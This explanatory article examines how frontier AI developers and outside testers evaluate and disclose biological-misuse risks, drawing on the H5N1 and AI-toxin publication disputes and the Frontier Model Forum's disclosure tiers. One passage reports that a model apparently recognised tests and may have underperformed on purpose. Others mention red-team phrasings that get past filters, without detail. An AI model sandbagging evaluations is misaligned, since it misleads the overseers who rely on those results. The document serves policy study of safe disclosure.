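# Publishing biosecurity evaluations of frontier AI models

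## What biosecurity evaluations measure and why publishing them is disputed

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause harm with biology, or whether the safeguards around the model prevent that. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run these tests before a release and describe them in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as SecureBio also run their own tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit, often gets access to a model before the public does.

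Biology is a dual-use field because much of what a scientist must know to make a vaccine would also help someone make a weapon. The first tests gave little cause for alarm. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) described two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024 in which people played attackers. Those with a language model did not plan significantly better than those with a search engine. By late 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) had placed OpenAI's flagship model far above the median human expert on every one of its knowledge tests. Publishing such a finding helps outsiders check a company's claims about its product, but it also lets would-be attackers know that the product may be worth trying.

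### The kinds of test

The simplest kind of evaluation is the knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which a computer can usually mark. Testers can repeat it on every new model with little effort and put the same questions to human experts for comparison. A high score does not show that a person with the answers could do the work. As Pannu and colleagues pointed out, an attacker would also need equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Publishing the score reveals little beyond a rough level of ability. Publishing the questions is riskier, because a hard question about a dangerous procedure, printed with its correct answer, can teach readers a small part of that procedure.

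Agentic tasks require the model to carry out a job of many steps, using software and correcting its own mistakes. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an example in which the research firm Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra work through a simulated laboratory project on three harmless stand-in organisms. These tests come closer to real work than question sets do, because a model may know every step of a procedure and still fail to join the steps together. However, a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory. Agentic tests can also catch abilities that arise when a model uses other software, which question sets miss. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns that an agent and a specialised biology program may together have abilities that neither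 shows alone. A tester would hesitate to publish the set-up of an agentic test, because a malicious user could use the same tools and instructions to get the model through the task.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and question the model, following up on any answer that looks promising. They find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend on who the specialists are and how long they spend, so they are hard to repeat. The transcripts are probably the most sensitive material that any evaluation produces, because they can contain both harmful answers and the methods used to get them.

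Developers also give experts a demanding scientific task and have other experts grade the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of such an exercise with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for those made with the earlier Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A summary that gave only one of these results would mislead, because the model saved a lot of time on plans that the graders did not expect to work.

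An uplift study directly measures uplift, the improvement in what people can do with a model's help compared with other tools such as internet search. Researchers give the model to one group but not another, then compare how the groups perform on paper or in a laboratory. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND explained in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean letting a participant build a weapon. Researchers use safe tasks instead, and readers have to judge how closely those tasks resemble the real ones. A detailed write-up could show an attacker which steps a model helps with most.

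Refusal tests measure how often a model declines requests, rather than how capable it is. SecureBio's BioTIER test mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk requests, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk ones and answered 99% of the harmless ones. Readers need both numbers, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the high-risk set but be useless to biologists. Publishing an overall refusal rate is fairly safe, but a breakdown by topic would show where the model is most likely to answer high-risk requests.

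### Safeguards off and safeguards on

A capability test is meant to measure what a model could do without safeguards, so testers try to turn them off. A safeguard test is meant to measure what a user can actually obtain with the safeguards on. The Frontier Model Forum draws the same distinction in its list of test types, where most capability tests take place before the developer adds safeguards and safeguard tests take place after.

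Testing a model with its safeguards "off" can mean more than one thing. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that the developer trains into the model. A system-level safeguard is a separate filter that blocks requests or answers. SecureBio tested the same underlying model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with both safeguards on, with only the filters off, and with both off.

A test score can mislead readers if the report doesn't say whether the model's safeguards were on. Suppose a company gives its model 100 difficult biology questions with the safeguards off, and the model answers them all and gets 80 right. The company then repeats the test with its filter on. The filter blocks 90 questions, and the model gets 8 of the remaining 10 right. Both 80% and 8% are accurate scores. But if the company publishes "8%" without explanation, readers will conclude that the model knows little biology and would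 be harmless without its filter. If it publishes "80%" without explanation, they will conclude that any member of the public can get expert help, when the filter blocks nine in ten of these questions.

Testers also use three different methods to count refusals, which makes the problem worse. The second run scores 8% if refusals count as wrong answers, 80% if they are left out (8 of 10), and 98% if they count as correct (8 plus 90). SecureBio leaves refusals out of its knowledge scores and warns that the results do not describe the help available to ordinary users.

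OpenAI used the other two for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that it offers only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. On a test of hazardous knowledge, it got 78.3% right, against 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It scored higher because it refused fewer questions, 9.4% against 29.2%, but the scores alone could be mistaken for a difference in knowledge of biology. OpenAI also calculated a score of 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6 by counting each refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. This cautious method may overstate the model's knowledge, since the model may not have known the answers it declined to give.

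Smaller test settings also affect scores. OpenAI lowered a SecureBio score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% on the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, because the tester had left web search on for Astra and off for the models in the comparison. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. For its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at the highest reasoning setting and safety tests at the lowest, which is closest to everyday use.

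A capability score can be too low even when the model's safeguards are off. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model performed below its ability in some of the tests. This is a guess, and the two sets of tests may measure different skills. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would not know that Sequitur's were different.

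Each result also applies to only one version and configuration of a model at one time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from those in earlier cards. A month later, the company released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models under the same names and assessed them again. Filters also change, sometimes faster than models do, so a refusal rate may be out of date within months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November the company recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said that the safeguards were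 as robust as before.

### How results feed decisions

Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The thresholds address two concerns, that a model may make it easier for people with little training to cause harm and that it may increase the maximum harm experts could do.

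Anthropic calls these levels CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 when it can stand in for the expert talent whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. The public gets Fable, and vetted users can get the more permissive Mythos. Anthropic's capability rating therefore covers both, although a refusal test would give different results for each. The card, published in September, places the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, a judgement Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty". Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2.

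OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. In 2025 it summarised High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Critical, the level above, includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, are at High in biology, and OpenAI has said it is beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical.

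Google DeepMind's equivalents are its Critical Capability Levels. Each marks a point at which a model could, without further safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to respond. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025.

Deciding whether a score crosses a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI treats 80% on the hazardous-knowledge test as an indication of High capability, and GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High mark on three of four tests once OpenAI had adjusted for refusals. But in July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic's decision on CB-2 is harder to follow from outside. thezvi agreed with it for Mythos 5.2 but complained that nobody outside knew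 what higher number would have changed the decision. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August records a revised one for novel biological and chemical weapons, so checking one of these decisions requires the rule in force at the time as well as the score.

### Reasons to publish

The company that sells a model usually also decides whether the model is safe to sell. Publishing the evaluations lets outsiders check that decision, but only if the report states which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and with which safeguards.

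Other scientists may also want to repeat the test. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* argues that openness about methods helps researchers replicate studies and learn which methods work. The corrected SecureBio score is a modest example. Two percentage points came from a search setting, and nobody could have spotted the mismatch without knowing how the tester had configured each model.

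Publication also helps people outside the AI industry prepare defences. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they can improve that screening if they learn what AI agents can now do. Health agencies and governments can use the same information to plan. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The Irish Times that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared". He also said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI adds in biology, which is a reason to publish evidence they can debate.

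The remaining reason to publish is public trust. Relman feared that a single serious mistake would destroy that trust for years, in medicine as well as in technology. Publishing does not guarantee trust, and a company that published only its reassuring results would deserve less of it.

### Four reasons to withhold

An information hazard is a risk from true information spreading to people who could misuse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2011. In a biosecurity evaluation, the hazard comes from particular details, such as a correct answer to a dangerous question or a working way around a filter. The remedy is to remove those details before publication and show them only to people with a reason to see them. The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers of disclosure are based on this reasoning. If the detail is a flaw the developer can fix, delay may be enough, and the Forum suggests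 that it can be shared more widely once it is fixed.

An attention hazard is a risk that arises because publication points people to a dangerous possibility, even if it gives no instructions. The usual example is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that he and his associates had become aware of biological weapons only when their enemies kept repeating how simple such weapons were to make. Redacting passages does little to reduce this risk, because the main finding is what draws attention, and a blacked-out paragraph may even show readers where to look. Restraint in framing and emphasis does help. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to a model that is especially good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page adds that it publishes on this subject only after domain experts have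 reviewed the material.

Test questions that leak onto the internet can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. This problem, called contamination, does not directly harm anyone, but the test loses its value, and a developer could mistake recall for a new ability or miss a real change. Testers therefore keep the questions private, publish the scores with a few samples, and write new questions from time to time. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner describes, goes further by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Keeping questions private still allows outside checks, because an independent tester can hold the questions and run them on any model.

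Commercial secrecy protects the developer. A company may not want competitors to learn how it trains a model or to copy a test that it paid experts to write. To address that concern, an independent reader can review the material under a confidentiality agreement and publish an attestation, a statement of what they saw and concluded. A legislature could also decide that the public interest outweighs the company's and require disclosure, though it would make little sense to require disclosure of a working method of causing harm.

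One item can raise several of these concerns. The Forum recommends keeping the details of biology-specific training data private, citing misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. An auditor bound to confidentiality could inspect that data without exposing it to competitors or attracting public notice, but whether the inspection added to the risk of misuse would depend on how securely the auditor handled the files. If a company gives only "security" as its reason for withholding the data, outsiders cannot tell whether a confidential audit would address its concern.

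## The bird flu papers of 2012 and the AI-designed toxin study of 2025

Virologists argued over whether to publish dangerous findings long before AI developers faced the question. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam submitted a paper on the bird flu virus H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. In nature, H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it has killed around half of those with a confirmed infection. Both groups had modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans.

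Health agencies could use the results to watch for similar changes in viruses from birds, but someone who wanted to start a pandemic could use them too.

### How the H5N1 papers came out in full

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Before either paper appeared, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, so the decision stayed with the government, the authors and the journals.

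In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind to give governments and scientists time to discuss them. The pause ended up lasting about a year. It applied to new laboratory work and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

A World Health Organization (WHO) panel met in Geneva that February to discuss the papers and favoured publishing both in full after a delay. Its reason was the public health value of the research, according to a note in *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop on similar problems in computational biology.

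The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of specific mutations might improve surveillance. Fouchier's revision also made it clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to the NIH that the meeting's agenda favoured publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included.

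Michael Imperiale, a virologist who was one of the board's first members, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the NIH had not heeded the initial recommendation. That is true, but the board had withdrawn the recommendation by the time the papers came out.

### Why redaction failed

Redaction would have worked only if researchers with a good reason to see the missing details had another way to get them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check their identities, send them the files and make sure they kept the files safe. Nobody had a system for doing this. Bruce Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the US government produced a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists. The government still had no working system when the board met again in March. Participants at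 the WHO meeting had considered restricted access and concluded it would be too hard to set up in the time available.

Export law was another obstacle. US export controls generally exempt published research, but the exemption might not have covered details that a journal had withheld, so sending those details to a foreign laboratory could have required a licence. Many of the people with the strongest claim to see them worked abroad, in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

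Redaction would also have removed only part of the risk. In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, Bostrom distinguishes between data hazards, which come from specific details such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was dangerous before anyone had a design for one. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board made its recommendation public, so the journals could have withheld the data but not the idea.

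Imperiale concluded that publication is "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous information. By then, researchers have already done the work and can take a rejected paper to another journal. He wanted scientists to learn to recognise security concerns before they start a project. He admitted that he had not known of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until he joined the board. After the dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to review worrying papers. By the time of the workshop, it had asked some authors for changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds.

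### The toxin study and its system of access

The toxin study began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether DNA synthesis companies' screening software, which compares each order with known sequences, would still recognise a toxin after an AI design tool had rewritten it. They tested this on a computer with one well-known toxin, and nearly all of the rewritten sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

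Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought a copy of their paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it. They shared it privately with a few trusted contacts instead. In Microsoft's podcast about the project, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. Security engineers use that term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

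The team then followed the usual practice in computer security of keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, the team worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the screening software. One of them, Twist Bioscience, helped extend the test from the original toxin to 72 proteins. In July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 member companies, about the flaw and how to fix it. The team posted a preprint that December. In October 2025 *Science* published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and eleven co-authors.

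In the 2025 study, researchers found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software often missed them, and that updated software caught most of them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that there were more than 75,000 variants and that a small fraction still got through after the update. Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a patch within two weeks, but the publisher of *Science* said that three of the four tools in the study were patched.

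The study does not show that the redesigned toxins would work. The researchers used a computer to predict each protein's shape and treated those that kept the original shape as the most likely to remain harmful. As James Diggans of Twist told the National Academies workshop, researchers cannot make such proteins in a laboratory to see whether they are "excellent weapons". Reviewers therefore have no direct way to tell how dangerous the results are.

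Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others feared the details would help an attacker. When the team submitted a version without the most sensitive material, the peer reviewers at *Science* asked the team to restore some of it.

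The solution was to print the findings in *Science* and give the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, control over the rest. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the co-authors, described how they decided what to hold back. For each item, they asked what someone might do with it and whether publishing it would make that easier than it already was. Much of the material passed this test, and the final paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out. The authors withheld three kinds of material:

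- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged
- the computer code for the whole process

Attaching the screening results makes the list of sequences more sensitive, because the results show which ones the software failed to flag. Each kind of material therefore has its own access tier.

A researcher who wants the data applies to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive the data, which includes a promise not to disclose it. Alexanian said that people who belong to a recognised institution, or have a good explanation for why they don't, should usually get access. If the committee turns down a request, it gives the applicant its reasons, which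 the applicant can dispute.

Under the 2025 study's access plan, IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and must hand the archive to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running. Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before this study. The NSABB had no equivalent programme in 2011. If it had, *Science* might have responded differently to the board's request.

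The arrangement still calls for caution, because IBBIS decides who may check a study that one of its own staff helped to write, and it does so with money from the company that led the study. The non-disclosure terms might also prevent a researcher who found a mistake in the restricted data from explaining it fully in public. Approved outsiders can repeat the analysis, which a redacted paper alone would not allow, but the arrangement cannot guarantee that every recipient will keep the files safe. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned the National Academies workshop that once anyone has access to a product, "it's out of your control".

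### The most cautious reviewer and the least cautious author

Diggans said that reviewers of the toxin study disagreed widely about the danger, and that their views tended to follow their own tolerance for risk. He also said that the most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors may keep removing material until every reviewer is satisfied. He wanted agreed categories of information hazard and a way to argue about them, so that experts did not "talk past each other".

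EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, had an easier time. Nick Sofroniew told the same workshop that outside reviewers of its model had agreed fairly readily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. Clear instructions probably do help, but they can also produce agreement by excluding the risks that reviewers would disagree about. Those may include rare catastrophes, which often seem hypothetical until they happen.

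Bostrom worried about the opposite problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which he wrote with fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers cases in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. In one example, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the discovery gets out despite the others' caution.

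The problem grows with the number of people who can act, even if all of them mean well. Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

The same arithmetic applies to Diggans's complaint. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless passage, and a single objection is enough to remove it, the passage has a 65% chance of being removed. Both calculations unrealistically treat the errors as independent. Scientists who have read the same papers will often make the same mistake, so a reviewer is less likely to err alone, but a majority is also less reliable.

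Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting alone. They can share their evidence and reasons, or agree to follow a rule such as a majority vote. If at least six of the ten laboratories had to favour publication, the chance of a harmful release in the example would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

In March 2012, a majority of the NSABB voted to publish Fouchier's paper, with six members against. The paper would have been blocked if a single objection had been enough. If any author could have decided alone, both papers might have come out in 2011 without a review.

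A majority vote is not always the best choice, because an editor who withholds a harmless passage can print it later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after people have copied it. That may justify giving cautious reviewers a veto over details that could contribute to a catastrophe. A veto over every sentence in a paper is much harder to justify, especially when the people who need the information to build defences have no other way to get it.

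### RAND's two-part assessment

A proposal from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, is one possible answer to Diggans's request for a more structured way to discuss hazards. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, sets out a procedure for the centre's own research that other institutions could adapt. It defines an information hazard much as Bostrom does, but focuses on hazards that could cause serious and widespread harm with little or no further work.

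Researchers complete Part I, a form with ten questions, while writing a proposal. They state whether the project might produce hazardous information. If so, they describe the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be and how they would reduce that harm. They also list the benefits, including any that society would lose if they kept the results secret. The form usually takes less than half an hour, and researchers can skip most of it if their project raises no concern.

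If the centre's leaders approve the project, the researchers complete Part II within eight weeks of starting the project, and no later than its halfway point. Part II has sixteen questions and takes about an hour. The researchers score the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 5 on four questions and the consequences from 1 to 5 on another four. They average each set, adjust the averages, and look up the two final scores in a five-by-five grid. The grid gives one of four risk groups, each with a recommended action.

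| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The researchers repeat both parts before they publish, in case the project has produced something they did not expect.

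As a harmless example, suppose a team discovers how to make cheap baker's yeast pass the test bakeries use to identify a premium strain. A dishonest supplier could use the method to overcharge bakeries, and some customers would get disappointing bread. In Part I, the team would record that risk and the benefit of warning bakeries that their test is unreliable. It might propose telling the test's makers before anyone else.

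Suppose the consequence scale measures damage to bakeries rather than to public health. In Part II the team gives likelihood scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3, and consequence scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2. If the adjustment leaves these unchanged, the finding belongs in the intermediate group. The team would publish that the test can fail but leave out how to fool it. If the makers had fixed the test by the end of the project, the team could lower its scores and might be able to publish more.

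Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can put very different risks in the same box when the probabilities are small. This matters more for pandemics than for yeast. If an event would kill a million people, a probability of 0.01% means 100 expected deaths and a probability of 1% means 10,000, yet both could get the same likelihood score. For unlikely but grave events, they recommend calculating the expected harm directly.

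The procedure could make disagreements like those over the toxin study easier to discuss, because a reviewer would have to say which score was wrong and why. It would not resolve them. The averages combine answers to different questions, not the opinions of different reviewers. The researchers also supply the first set of scores, and Imperiale thought that scientists were often optimistic about the value of their work and unaware of its risks.

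RAND also keeps the final decision inside the centre. Its leaders can call in a review board with outside experts, but the board only advises them. Even a careful decision might not influence another laboratory with the same result, so the procedure does not remove the unilateralist's curse. The public also might not learn why the leaders withheld something, although Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing statistics and anonymised summaries of their decisions.

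### How an AI evaluation differs

The H5N1 papers described fixed facts about a virus, so a delay would have given health agencies time to prepare but would not have made the information obsolete. But if a tester finds a way past an AI model's filter, the developer can often repair the filter before publishing an account of the problem, much as Horvitz's team waited for the screening companies to update their software.

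A developer can't repair everything this way. A better filter does not remove dangerous knowledge from the model behind it. If the developer has released the weights publicly, it cannot update copies already downloaded. The toxin study also shows that a fix may be partial, and describing the original flaw could then help an attacker look for what remains.

The bird flu papers and AI model evaluations also differ in who needs the withheld details. Laboratories in many countries could have used the H5N1 mutations for surveillance, which made restricted access difficult to organise. Usually only the developer can fix a flaw in an AI model's filter, and it may already have the details. Outsiders need them mainly to check that the fix works and that the developer has described the danger honestly. A small group of reviewers could do much of that checking, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed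 three tiers of disclosure for such evaluations. For specialised biological AI tools, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing access to the tools themselves on their level of risk.

An AI developer also has a stronger commercial interest in the result. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reputations to gain from publishing, but they were not selling the virus. An alarming result could delay a model's release or drive away customers, though a high score might also help sales to scientists by showing how capable the model is in biology. The toxin study involved commercial interests too, since Twist helped expose a flaw in the screening that its own industry relied on. But several companies and a nonprofit took part, and *Science* could refuse to publish without more detail. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the report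 on its own website does not need a journal's agreement, and can withhold a result without convincing anyone else that the danger is real.

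## The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers of disclosure

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include six of the largest AI developers, published their shared guidance on what to disclose about a biosecurity evaluation. The brief sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and private.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to the Forum's *Our mission* page, its members fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum says it does not lobby, although its *Publications* page lists comments to US agencies and testimony to a House subcommittee.

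The Forum held discussions with unnamed experts to write the brief, which it presents as the "preliminary thinking" of its member firms. In September 2026, eighteen months later, it still listed the brief as preliminary and had not added a revised version.

### What belongs in each tier

The Frontier Model Forum says a developer should share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The brief covers 18 kinds of information. The Forum marks eight of them as dependent on the result, so an alarming finding could move them to a different tier.

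| Tier | Usual contents | Contents that depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' backgrounds, limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods |
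| 3. Private | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

The public items should let a reader understand the test and judge its quality. Readers need to know participants' training, for example, because a study of experienced virologists may not apply to beginners. The Forum also wants developers to publish a model's accuracy and overall risk level before and after safeguards. That would prevent confusion between a score of 80% with the filter off and one of 8% with it on. If the benchmark is private, the developer should still publish one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

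Trusted networks include government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and important suppliers. They can see the full threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where AI would help. Experts need it to judge whether a test measures the right thing, but a full threat model can come close to a plan of attack. For the gravest threats, the Forum would keep most of the threat model private. Detailed methods also belong in this tier because they may include hazardous data or a benchmark that a company wants to keep private. The Forum would not publish the detailed methods of uplift studies.

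The second tier also includes the detailed interpretation of results. The drawback is that the public may learn a model's score and risk level without learning how the developer got from the score to the risk level. This was thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

The private tier is for those who must protect against the risk, mainly the developer and sometimes the evaluator or a national security agency. It includes any working method of exploiting a particular model. The developer can share the method more widely once it has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. The deadline stops a company from hiding a flaw indefinitely by never fixing it, but it could also expose a flaw that nobody can fix, such as one in a model with public weights.

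Training data stays private too, but a developer may announce that it left out a subject such as virology.

### How an alarming result shrinks the public version

The Frontier Model Forum lets researchers publish less after an alarming result, because some details become risky to share. For example, naming the model is good practice when a test finds nothing worrying, but after a test finds a serious weakness, an attacker could learn from the name which model to use. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general information, such as the overall risk level. Footnotes to the brief extend this flexibility to the branch of biology and details about participants.

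As a harmless example, suppose the makers of a prized blue cheese fear that chatbots will help amateurs counterfeit it. A developer recruits 60 amateur cheese-makers and gives half of them its new model and the other half internet search. Judges taste the cheeses without knowing who made them.

If 4 of the 30 people with the model fool the judges, compared with 3 of the 30 with internet search, the result is reassuring. Suppose instead that 21 people with the model fool the judges, compared with 3 with internet search, and that a tester also finds a way of phrasing requests that makes the model reveal a dairy's secret recipe. A cautious developer could use the Forum's exceptions to publish much less in the second case.

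| Item | Public version, reassuring result | Public version, alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version | Name and version |
| Field | Food microbiology | Biology |
| Method | Trial against internet search | Trial against internet search |
| Participants | 60 amateurs, with their years of experience | 60 amateurs |
| Sample task | A question about ripening, without the mould's name | None |
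| Finding | 4 of 30 succeeded with the model and 3 of 30 without it | "High risk" |
| Limitations | Small trial | Small trial |

After the alarming result, trusted experts would get the numbers and the stage of cheese-making the model had helped with. Only the developer and a few others would see the phrasing that revealed the recipe. If the developer blocked that phrasing, it could publish more.

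A bolder developer could also publish the figures of 21 and 3. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum recommends reporting how participants performed, because it thinks this is unlikely to add to the risk. An outside reader who sees only "high risk" cannot tell whether 21 people succeeded or 8, or whether the developer set a sensible threshold for that label.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

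Some experts want developers to disclose more when they make an inability claim, a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. They reason that an account of a test that found no dangerous ability should be less useful to an attacker. They also argue that outsiders have more need to check such a claim, because the developer is using it to argue that the model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum reports this argument without adopting it as a rule.

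The extra openness also makes sense because a model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success, since the test may have been poor. In the reassuring version of the cheese trial, the model's users did better by only about 3 percentage points, but with 30 people in each group, the trial cannot rule out a true improvement of around 20 points. The participants may also have had too little practice with the model. Readers would need to know the size of the trial and the training participants received to judge the result.

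The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outside reviewers can check such a claim by tracing it to the evidence and looking for hidden assumptions. They may also repeat tests in which a model scored just below a threshold. However, the Forum thinks limited checks may be enough for models far from a threshold, and it warns that full replication may be impossible if it would reveal sensitive techniques or company secrets. In effect, the Forum supports review by selected assessors, which is a weaker demand than public openness.

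One weakness in the experts' argument is that the questions behind a low score may be unsafe to publish even if the score itself is safe. Their correct answers are just as dangerous if every current model got them wrong. The extra openness should therefore apply to the test's design, the number of attempts and the testers' effort, while the hazardous questions stay private.

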